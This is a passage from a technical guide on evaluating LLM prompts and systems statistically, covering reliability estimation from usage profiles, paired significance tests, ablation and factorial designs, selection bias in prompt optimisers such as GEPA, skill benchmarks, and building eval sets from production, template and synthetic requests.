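P(x) is the probability of request x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. This version assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same request and that the grader makes no mistakes. For a language model, F(x) becomes the probability of failure on x.

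Suppose the refund retailer grouped its million requests a month and somehow knew these figures:

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Failure probability | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 95% | 0.01% | 95 |
| Faulty goods | 4.9% | 0.1% | 49 |
| Part payment by gift card | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

The sum is 154 errors per million requests, or 0.0154%. An eval set with equal numbers of each kind would have an expected failure rate of 0.37%, which is 24 times too high. It would also draw the team's attention to gift cards, which have the highest failure rate, although ordinary returns produce more than nine times as many errors. An eval set that left out a kind of request that often fails could instead give a figure that was too low.

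Grouping requests hides some variation, because customers can ask for the same thing in thousands of ways. A calculator can treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, but a language model may answer two equivalent requests differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. He therefore adds a second layer to the calculation, in which the failure probability for "return an unopened kettle after 31 days" is an average over the wordings customers use, weighted by how often they use each one. Testing one wording doesn't measure that average, and neither does the 76-point gap, which doesn't show how often real users choose the bad formats.

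### Rare faults and common failures

The best-known evidence for separating the two kinds of testing comes from a 1984 study of IBM software. Edward Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, grouped the faults he found by how long an average user would run the product before meeting each one.

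| Average time before one user meets the fault | Share of fixes | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. IBM presumably learned of them because so many customers ran the products. Across 5,000 installations, such a fault would appear about once a year. The pattern was similar in all nine products, with the rarest class making up 31% to 34% of the faults in each.

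The number of bugs fixed is a poor guide to how much more reliable software has become. The two rarest classes of fault accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would encounter, while the two most common accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. To explain why, Zhao calculates that removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single five-year fault prevents 0.2.

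Cobb and Mills promoted a development method built around usage testing, which tests a program as people ordinarily use it. They calculated from Adams's figures that fixing a fault found this way adds 21 times as much to the mean time between failures as fixing one found by coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through a program. But they assumed that coverage testing finds a rare fault as easily as a common one, whereas a good tester has some idea of which faults matter.

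Frankl and colleagues calculated how much depends on that tester's judgement. In one of their examples, a program has six faults. One causes failures on 1% of inputs and the other five on 0.1% each, so the program fails on 1.5% of inputs in total. The team has six tests and wants to reduce the total to 1% or less, so it must find either the large fault or all five small ones. Six tests drawn from ordinary use have a 5.8% chance of success. A debug tester who aims one test at the part of the program containing each fault, and is certain to expose the five small ones, always succeeds. If each of those five tests has a 50% chance of exposing its fault, the tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time.

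That tester would feel productive but would do slightly worse than random sampling at meeting the target. With better judgement, debug testing would do much better. Frankl and colleagues therefore found that neither method is generally better for improving software. But they concluded that debug testing can't demonstrate the reliability a team has achieved, because the team can't be sure that its tests match the faults actually present.

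Language models may also have a few common kinds of failure and many rare ones. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 14 models in which two error types accounted for 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. This is weaker evidence than Adams's. One of the two types, AssertionError, often means little more than that the program ran and gave a wrong answer, so it can cover many different faults. The study also counted failures on a benchmark, whose mix of problems may not match what users ask.

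### Why repeated fixing brings diminishing returns

A team that tests with ordinary requests and fixes each fault as it appears removes the common faults first, and its progress then slows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by applying a reliability growth model to failure data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. Such a model estimates a program's current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers repair it.

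After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th failure, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken about 70 times that long in total. The estimated mean time to failure had risen less than fourfold, while the testing time had risen nearly twelvefold.

Progress slows because rarer faults take more testing to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. If a fault causes failures with probability p, it takes an average of 1/p random requests to appear, and removing it lowers the failure rate by p. At a million refund requests a month, an error class that affects one request in 100 appears after about 100 random requests, and fixing it prevents 10,000 errors a month. An error class that affects one request in 10,000 appears after about 10,000 requests, and fixing it prevents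 100 errors a month, so it takes 100 times as much testing for a hundredth of the benefit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, reproduces an example from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. A program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed, 0.26% after three, and 0.077% after six. The second and third fixes together cut the failure rate by a factor of 377, and the next three cut it by a factor of 3.4.

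Discovering new kinds of failure may slow in the same way for language models. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures. But they assume the rule behind this estimate and haven't measured how discoveries accumulate in a single deployed system.

Most growth models also assume that every fix works. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from faults introduced during attempts to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini cite the same study as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good.

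Prompts are probably more exposed to this problem than programs. A programmer can often confine a repair to one function, but the model reads the whole prompt for every request, so a new sentence about gift cards might change how it handles an ordinary return. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat a prompt change as a repair, and want the team to document it and retest whatever it affects. It is hard to tell which behavior a prompt change doesn't affect, and so what the team can safely leave out of the retest.

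A stronger model won't necessarily solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally safer and less sensitive to changes in wording, but often less consistent from one run to the next. Reasoning models were more reliable than other models, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

To know whether fixes are helping, a team also has to record how much the system was used. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, times when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, from four companies over two years, and found that total counts ranked the companies differently from counts per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than chance alone would predict, and once the analysis allowed for this, the fall could not be distinguished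 from no change. If the retailer's wrong decisions drop from 154 to 120 in the month after an edit, the team should check whether the number of requests dropped too.

### The argument against claims of one in a billion

Butler and Finelli wrote about software that can kill people, such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. A team running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and such systems were so expensive that teams could rarely run more than ten.

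Reliability growth models don't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of the program that reached 0.077%, and extended it to the rate required for aircraft. To reach that rate, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and testing at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years to reveal the last one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by several routes, including inference from long periods without failure. They also considered whether a good development process could supply the missing evidence, but found too few records of how reliable the products of each method had been. They argued that a team might build software that meets such a requirement but be unable to know it until after a great deal of use.

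### How far the argument reaches

One failure in 100,000 requests is a very different target from the ones in these results, so the results don't show that it is impossible to verify. Butler and Finelli classify systems by failures per hour. They call a rate below 10⁻⁷ "ultrareliability", 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate reliability, and anything worse low reliability. The retailer's target is 10⁻⁵ per request, which must be multiplied by the number of requests per hour to get an hourly rate.

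The retailer handles about 1,390 requests an hour, so at 10⁻⁵ per request it would see 0.014 failures an hour, or one every three days. That is low reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale. A small shop that used the same prompt once a day would see about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, which counts as moderate reliability only because the prompt runs less often.

The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate per request. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a tester sees one failure in 100,000 random requests on average, however long customers would take to send that many. Butler and Finelli concede that this makes testing more practical for systems that people use slowly and engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their aircraft requirement is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives an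 input a day, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They set such slowly used systems aside because they were writing about real-time control.

A refund prompt is much closer to the case Butler and Finelli set aside. If each decision takes five seconds, 100,000 decisions take nearly six days one after another, or less than three hours with fifty running at once. Showing with reasonable confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵ takes several times as many runs, but still days rather than centuries. Even in the period Butler and Finelli were writing about, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs.

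The fitted trend also makes an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per input look more attainable than lower rates. It predicts that reaching 10⁻⁵ would take eight fixes, and that finding the eighth fault would take about 65,000 random inputs. The same calculation for all six programs in the experiment gives between three and 18 fixes. These extrapolations are rough, and a team would still have to test the final version to check the prediction.

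Running the tests is therefore affordable, but grading them may take too long. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. If a person needed one minute to establish the correct decision for each refund request, 100,000 requests would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Code can compare the model's decisions with the correct ones almost instantly, but only after someone or something has supplied the correct ones.

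Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described the same shift in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looked back on their earlier paper after 20 years. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also said that other writers had often misread the earlier paper as setting a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability that anyone could demonstrate. They thought it would be absurd to apply one limit to every system. The earlier paper had shown how much failure-free operation a claim required and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible.

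They said they would emphasize confidence more if they were rewriting the paper. A claim that a system fails less than once in 100,000 requests is never certain, partly because the number of tests is limited and partly because an assumption behind them may be wrong.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the test requests resemble real ones. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, called this the main problem with the statistical approach. The retailer has no traffic to sample before launch. Once the system is live, some customers will try to cheat, and one who finds a wording that gets undeserved refunds will reuse it and perhaps post it online. Zhao accepts that a reliability estimate doesn't cover people who choose their inputs to defeat the system. He also presents his approach as a research agenda that nobody has yet tested as a whole.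 Even so, the basic point that debug tests don't measure a failure rate is hard to fault, and it applies to a target of 1% as much as to one of 0.001%.

A team can avoid having to demonstrate a very low failure rate for the model by relying on it less. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper, guidelines for the British nuclear industry didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. Bertolino and Strigini suggest another option for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. With enough checking, an engineer might reasonably be 90% sure that such a program has no faults, and a program without faults won't fail however often people use it.

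Comparing a delivery date with a 30-day limit is about as simple. The retailer could have the model read the customer's message and let ordinary code look up the delivery date and count the days. The model might still pick the wrong order, but it could no longer miscount the days.

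## Whether a prompt change caused the gain

Suppose the refund retailer rewrites its rule about final-sale goods. Version 1 of the prompt passed 170 of 200 test cases (85%), and version 2 passes 178 (89%). The new rule may have caused the gain, but the model may also have handled a few borderline requests differently on the second run, the extra text may have helped for some unrelated reason, or version 2 may have scored highest of several drafts by chance.

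### Counting the cases that changed

Both versions ran on the same 200 cases, so the team can compare them case by case.

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 passes** | 164 | 6 |
| **Version 1 fails** | 14 | 16 |

The 180 cases on which the versions agree don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the 20 that changed. Of these, 14 went from fail to pass and 6 from pass to fail. If the edit made no real difference, each changed case would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, about 12% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, and the 12% is its p-value. Researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they call a difference real, so the four-point gain may be due to chance.

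The evidence could have been much stronger with the same totals. If version 2 had gained eight cases and lost none, the p-value would be 0.8%. If it had gained 20 and lost 12, the p-value would be 22%. A team that records only "85%, then 89%" can't tell these results apart.

Pairing helps because the two versions tend to fail on the same cases. If the set happens to contain many hard requests, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this for language models. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the scores move together. For the retailer, treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of −2.6 to +10.6 points. Pairing narrows it to −0.3 to +8.3 points.

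Pairing also reduces the number of cases a team needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the required number of cases was typically 2.15 times as high when calculated without pairing. By the paper's formula, the retailer would need about 480 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gain, if the two versions' results differ on one case in ten. Without pairing, it would need about 1,100 cases for each version.

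These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size. Ten paraphrases of the kettle request are also related, so they provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than ten.

Miller's intervals also rely on the normal approximation, which is poor for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evals of 100 cases and found that intervals meant to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a prompt passes all 20 cases, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the prompt could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this example extends from 84% to 100%. The approximation also overstates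 the evidence for the retailer's edit, giving a p-value of about 7% instead of 12%.

A case-by-case comparison also shows what an edit may have broken. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tuned a prompt for classifying legal evidence and tested it on 49 new questions. Tuning gained eight correct answers and lost nine, so the total fell by only one. Some cases would change without any edit, as they did in *WatchPoint*. The retailer can measure how often this happens by running version 1 twice, and can reduce it by repeating each case. It should still read the six lost cases, because if all six concern goods that arrived damaged, the new final-sale rule is a likely cause whatever the p-value.

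### Removing one instruction at a time

If version 2 contains three edits, even a clear gain doesn't show which edit produced it. The usual way to find out is ablation, in which the team removes one instruction, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and reruns the same cases.

Ablation works well when each instruction has an independent effect. *PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic reasoning, removed four parts of a prompt in turn: the worked examples, the list of constraints, the checking procedure and the format rules. On the smallest of three models, the separate losses added up to 60 points, and removing all four parts together also lowered the score by 60. On the largest model, the separate losses added up to only 16 points, but removing everything lowered the score by 39. The larger model could probably make up for one missing part by using the others. A team that tested each part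 separately on that model would have underestimated the prompt's total effect.

Instructions can also depend on each other. Suppose the retailer considers two additions, "count from the delivery date" and "quote both dates before deciding", and gets these pass rates.

| | Without "count from the delivery date" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Without "quote both dates"** | 85% | 86% |
| **With it** | 86% | 91% |

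Either instruction alone adds one point, so a team that tried them separately might drop both. Together they add six points, four of which appear only when both are present. Removing either one from the finished prompt lowers the score by five points, so adding the two losses together would overstate the pair's effect as ten points. Statisticians call the extra four points an interaction, and a test of every combination, like this one, a factorial design.

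Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a larger factorial test on 164 programming problems. They combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and tested all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models. With one combination, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points lower than the three separate effects predicted. That was the largest of 40 such estimates, so luck probably inflated it, and the newer GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect. Tests of one factor at a time would have missed the effect, which matters more than its exact size.

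The number of combinations doubles with each instruction, from 16 for four instructions to 1,024 for ten. A fractional design tests only some of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of the 16 combinations of four components. One such design tests the prompt with none of the components, with all four, and with each of the six possible pairs. Each component is then present in half the prompts, and interactions between two components can't distort the estimate of any component's average effect. However, the design can't distinguish an interaction between two components from an interaction between the other two, so finding out which pair caused a surprising result takes further runs.

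For a long prompt, a team can first look for instructions that have no effect. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removed each part of a prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed. In one arithmetic problem, removing a line about units changed all five sampled answers, while removing another instruction changed none. This method needs no answer key. It can suggest which lines have no effect on the cases tested, but it can't show whether the other lines help or harm.

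### Length, wording and model version

Adding a rule also makes a prompt longer, and the length or the phrasing could affect the score by itself. Replacing the new rule with irrelevant text of the same length is a possible control, but irrelevant text can also lower the score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for additions that would lower a model's score on competition mathematics. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so the remarks had somehow changed how the model interpreted the formatting rule.

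*Spurious Prompts* (2026) found the opposite effect, with irrelevant text raising a small model's accuracy on reasoning problems. The retailer should therefore test several fillers rather than rely on one. It should also test three or four wordings of the new rule. If only one wording produces the gain, the gain comes from the phrasing rather than the rule itself, and it may disappear when something else in the prompt changes.

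The model also has to stay the same. Mitra and Mahmud cite a study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse when providers updated their hosted models. If version 1 of the prompt ran in March and version 2 in May, a model update may have caused the gain. The team should run both versions on the same dated release of the model, at about the same time and with the same grader.

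### The best of twenty prompts

Most teams write more than one new version. Suppose the retailer drafts 20 prompts, all with a true pass rate of 85%, and scores each on its own random set of 100 cases. The scores will scatter around 85% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On average, the best score will be a little over 91%, and there is an 88% chance that at least one prompt will reach 90%. The prompt with the best score will still pass only 85% of the time after release.

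Scoring all 20 prompts on the same 100 cases reduces the problem, because an unusually easy or hard set of cases affects all their scores. If any two prompts get different results on about ten cases, the winner's score will be roughly four points too high instead of six.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the apparent gain when no draft is really better:

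expected apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of drafts, n is the number of cases, and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences from the original prompt. Using four times as many cases halves the false gain, while doubling the number of drafts from 20 to 40 raises it by about a tenth. The formula overestimates the false gain by about 30% for 20 independent drafts, so Giummarra and colleagues also ran a simulation. They took the real differences between two prompts, subtracted the average gain, flipped the signs at random and kept the best of k results. They repeated this 20,000 times to estimate the gains that luck alone could produce.

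Two of their results show why the number of attempts matters. In both, an automatic optimiser working on mathematics problems with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 6.0 points on the cases used for selection. One optimiser had tried 20 edits on 50 problems, where the simulation gave a median false gain of 6.2 points, and its gain shrank to 0.4 points on new problems. The other had compared three candidates on 100 problems, where luck would produce a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and it kept a gain of 4.4 points on new problems.

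A prompt can score much higher on the selection cases and still do worse on new ones. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, one optimiser raised the score on general-knowledge questions from 62.0 to 77.6 during selection, but on new questions the optimised prompt scored 3.2 points lower than the original.

### How a held-out set wears out

Developers can correct for this by choosing the winner on the eval set, then running it and the original prompt once on the held-out set. Luck inflates the winner's score on the eval set, because that score was used to choose it. The held-out cases played no part in the choice, so the paired comparison on them is a fair estimate of the gain on similar cases.

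The held-out test stays fair only if the team accepts the first result. If the winning prompt disappoints and the team keeps editing and retesting it, then releases the best of five attempts, the held-out set has become a selection set. If the five prompts are equally good and disagree with each other as often as before, the best will look between two and three points better than it is, even if nobody reads the held-out cases.

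Reading the test cases inflates the score much more. In one experiment, Mitra and Mahmud let their optimiser see the test questions as feedback, and it scored 95.3%. It scored 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

A team can keep its held-out set reliable for longer by deciding in advance when to use it and recording every use, including the failures. After several decisions, the team should move the old cases into the eval set and collect new ones. Statisticians have also devised a "reusable holdout", which adds noise to the held-out results and reveals them only when they differ noticeably from the development results. With only 100 cases, the noise would probably hide the differences a team cares about, so collecting new cases is simpler.

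### How an automatic optimiser works

Automatic prompt optimisers make these precautions more important because they can try hundreds of edits in an afternoon. Agrawal and colleagues' optimiser, GEPA, keeps a pool of prompts and works as follows.

1. It divides the development cases into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the team's original prompt on the validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback cases, saving the traces and a written explanation of each grade.
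3. A language model reads the prompt, the traces and the explanations, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same small batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. It repeats the process until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

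In the second step, GEPA finds the prompts that do best on each validation case and drops any that another prompt equals or beats on every case. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more cases. A refund prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good with gift cards can therefore still be chosen, and later prompts can keep what it does well. On four tasks, this method gained 12.4 points, while always editing the best prompt so far gained 6.1.

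On test questions not used for tuning, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser, raised it to 58.7. With a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the score from 45.2 to 54.9 using fewer than 4,000 runs on average. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model itself, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs.

Later tests on new cases found smaller and less dependable gains. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. They tuned it on 24 cases, selected a prompt using another 24 validation cases, and tested that prompt on 500 cases on different topics. The selected prompt raised the agent's score by 20.2 points on the validation cases and 7.9 on the test cases. Two more optimisation runs gained 13.0 and 11.2 points on the same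 test set, so the improvement was real, but the validation score did not reliably predict its size.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues expected this copying to explain the inflated validation score, but the score rose by only 9.0 points on the copied questions. They concluded that the inflation came from choosing among candidate prompts using only 24 cases and an unreliable grader. When they removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation, the shortened prompt retained 57% of the gain on 100 new cases. That share is uncertain because the 95% interval for the shortened prompt's gain included zero.

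The written explanations seem to matter a lot. When Lumer and colleagues gave the optimiser only an overall score, its prompts did 2.1 points worse than the original on new cases, but they did 7.5 points better when it received separate feedback on each criterion. Each condition was run only twice, but the result fits the advice to learn why a prompt failed before editing it.

GEPA's gains also depend on the task and the model. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised accuracy on mathematics from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen, but didn't help either model on general-knowledge questions. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts did worse than handwritten ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they hadn't been tuned for. Agrawal and colleagues, however, gained 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 Mini with prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B. A team that changes models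 should therefore compare the tuned prompt with the original again on the new model.

### Crediting a gain to a skill

The same problems arise when a team credits a skill with an improvement. The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of a model and its surrounding software in 7,308 runs. Li and colleagues found that skills written by people raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. When models wrote down their own procedures before starting work, their pass rate averaged 1.3 points lower than with no skill.

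In the newer, 87-task version, the average gain was 16.6 points, and skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. The models and many of the tasks changed between versions, so the similar averages don't show that the benefit of skills has stayed constant. For this reason, *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable.

Self-written skills did worse in the newer version, where each model first wrote skills with Anthropic's skill-creator and then attempted the task. The three combinations tested this way fell 8 to 12 points below their no-skill scores. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes never opened the skills they had written, used effort needed for the task on writing them, or wrote confident but wrong instructions. The result therefore measures the whole procedure of writing and then using a skill, and is weaker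 evidence about the quality of the text alone.

The losses from human-written skills are less certain. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, and the largest loss was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs, which could be due to chance. But the traces showed plausible causes, such as a skill that prescribed an elaborate method where the model's usual approach would have worked.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length, so some of the average gain could come from the extra text. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since compact skills gained 19.0 points and the longest ones only 0.7. But the long and short skills belonged to different tasks, so that comparison is also uncontrolled.

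The gain also depends on whether the model opens the skill. Writing for Tessl, a company that sells skill evaluations, Shaposhnikov (2026) reports a gain of about 20 points in *A Proposed Framework For Evaluating Skills*. In that test, Claude Code was instructed to use the skill and did so on 98% of tasks. Without that instruction, it used the skill on 41%. The grading also favoured the agent that had read the skill, because it mainly checked whether the agent had followed the skill's guidance. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a factorial test closer to ordinary use. It compares no skill, a hand-picked skill and a library from which the agent must choose, each with and without memory of earlier work.

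A small test can be enough to detect a large effect. In *How to Evaluate Agent Skills (And Why You Should)*, Shah ran three tasks across five models for OpenHands, a maker of coding agents. On one task, a security check of software packages, the agents passed none of ten runs without the skill and all ten with it. If the skill made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about once in 90,000 experiments.

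On a spreadsheet task, the agents passed seven of ten runs without the skill and eight of ten with it. Two identical systems that each pass 75% of the time would differ by at least one pass in 79% of such experiments, so this result is no evidence of a gain. Shah describes it as "mildly positive" and notes that at least one model did worse with the skill. A team would need about 290 independent runs with the skill and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of telling a true 70% pass rate from a true 80%. NVIDIA ran each test task only once per condition for 85% of its published skills, so its average over hundreds of skills is much more trustworthy than the score of any one skill.

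## How to build a larger eval set

Distinguishing a 70% pass rate from an 80% one takes hundreds of runs, so a team that starts with 50 cases soon needs more. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar say that eval sets often grow to 100 cases or more, and that their size should depend on coverage. Every important workflow and known failure needs a case, but the set has to stay cheap enough to run often. A set that must also represent the traffic or detect small differences can run to thousands of cases, and what its results mean depends on where the cases came from.

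| Source of cases | Useful for | Doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random production requests | Estimating how often the system fails | Much about rare kinds of request |
| User reports | Finding failures that bothered someone | How common those failures are |
| Hand-written edge cases | Settling what the policy requires | Whether customers ever ask |
| Synthetic requests | Testing before launch and filling gaps | How often customers send such requests |
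| Templates with variable slots | Testing one rule on many dates or amounts | The effect of unfamiliar wording |

### Production requests and user reports

A team can replay a random sample of production requests through a new version of the system before releasing it. Each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as it does in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often various kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Where a rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays had predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparisons. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in only 7 of 13.

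The predicted rates were less dependable. The worst prediction for one release was 1.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test and live environments, rather than to unrepresentative conversations. Their sample also left out business customers and conversations with attachments. If the refund retailer left out attachments too, its sample would lack customers' photographs of damaged goods.

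Production requests arrive without correct answers, so someone has to label them. User reports are quicker to turn into cases because the customer has identified a failure, but Anthropic describes them as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. For example, a customer who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to report it. Selecting traces by length, by number of retries or with a classifier also makes the sample less representative, so hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch.

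### Templates

A template is a request with slots, such as "I bought a [product], it arrived on [date], and I'd like to return it." Code fills the slots and computes the correct decision from the policy, so a thousand cases take little more work to prepare than ten. Templates suit rules with sharp boundaries. The retailer can test days 29, 30 and 31 after delivery for every month of the year, including February in a leap year.

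Cases from one template, like paraphrases, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Miller measured a similar effect on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems with ten language versions of each. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent, so they provided about as much evidence as 700 independent questions. If the retailer filled each of 40 templates 50 times, and results within each template were as strongly correlated as those for each MGSM problem, the 2,000 cases would provide about as much evidence as 135 independent ones. Writing new templates would therefore help more than filling the old ones again.

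### Generating synthetic requests

A common mistake is to ask a model for "test queries" without further guidance, which produces generic and repetitive requests. Husain and Shankar's method on hamel.dev starts by naming the dimensions along which requests vary, chosen because the team suspects they cause failures. The retailer might choose these:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Reason for return | Changed mind, faulty, arrived damaged |
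| Type of item | Ordinary, final sale |
| Days since delivery | 5, 31, 200, 400 |
| Payment | Bank card, gift card plus bank card |
| Dates in the message | Order and delivery, order only, none |

Someone then writes 20 combinations by hand, each with one value from every dimension, partly to learn about the problem. For example, a final-sale item that arrived damaged 200 days ago exposes a gap in the policy, which sets no deadline for reporting damage. The policy's owner has to decide whether to set one before anyone can grade the case.

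Next, the team uses a model to produce more combinations. The retailer's dimensions allow 144, and the team can list them all and have the model remove any that make no sense. This guarantees coverage and works well when most combinations are possible. When most are impossible, the team can ask the model to propose combinations directly, which gives more realistic ones but tends to miss rare situations.

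A model then turns each combination into a request in a separate step, which makes the wording less repetitive. For example, a faulty ordinary item, 200 days after delivery, with split payment and only an order date, might become: "hi, the kettle i got with my birthday voucher (paid the rest by card) has stopped heating. ordered it back in january, can i get my money back?" The correct decision is to approve, because the policy allows a year for faulty goods. Someone should check that each request still contains the details that determine its answer, since "approve" would be wrong here if the model had left out the fault.

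The team then runs the requests through the whole system and reads the traces.

### What synthetic requests leave out

Half of the retailer's 144 combinations involve a gift card, compared with 0.1% of its real requests. If the model gets 12 of those 72 cases wrong, the retailer has found a real problem. But the number of customers affected depends on how many pay by gift card and how they phrase their requests. In the eval set, the retailer chose the share of gift card cases and a model made up the phrasing, so the 12 failures alone can't show how many customers are affected.

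*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared synthetic and real questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed to ask. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical synthetic question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas a student might just write "Timetable?"

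The academic calendar, which the synthetic set didn't cover, accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions. Nearly half of their questions couldn't be answered from any single document, often because they needed live or personal information, and the synthetic set never tested whether the chatbot would say that it couldn't answer.

These differences led to a bad design choice. The search method that did best on synthetic questions found the right document among its top five results for 90% of them, but for only 53% of the students' questions. On the students' questions, it did no better than the fastest alternative, which took an eighth as long. Adding synthetic questions didn't help, because they covered more documents without becoming more like what students asked.

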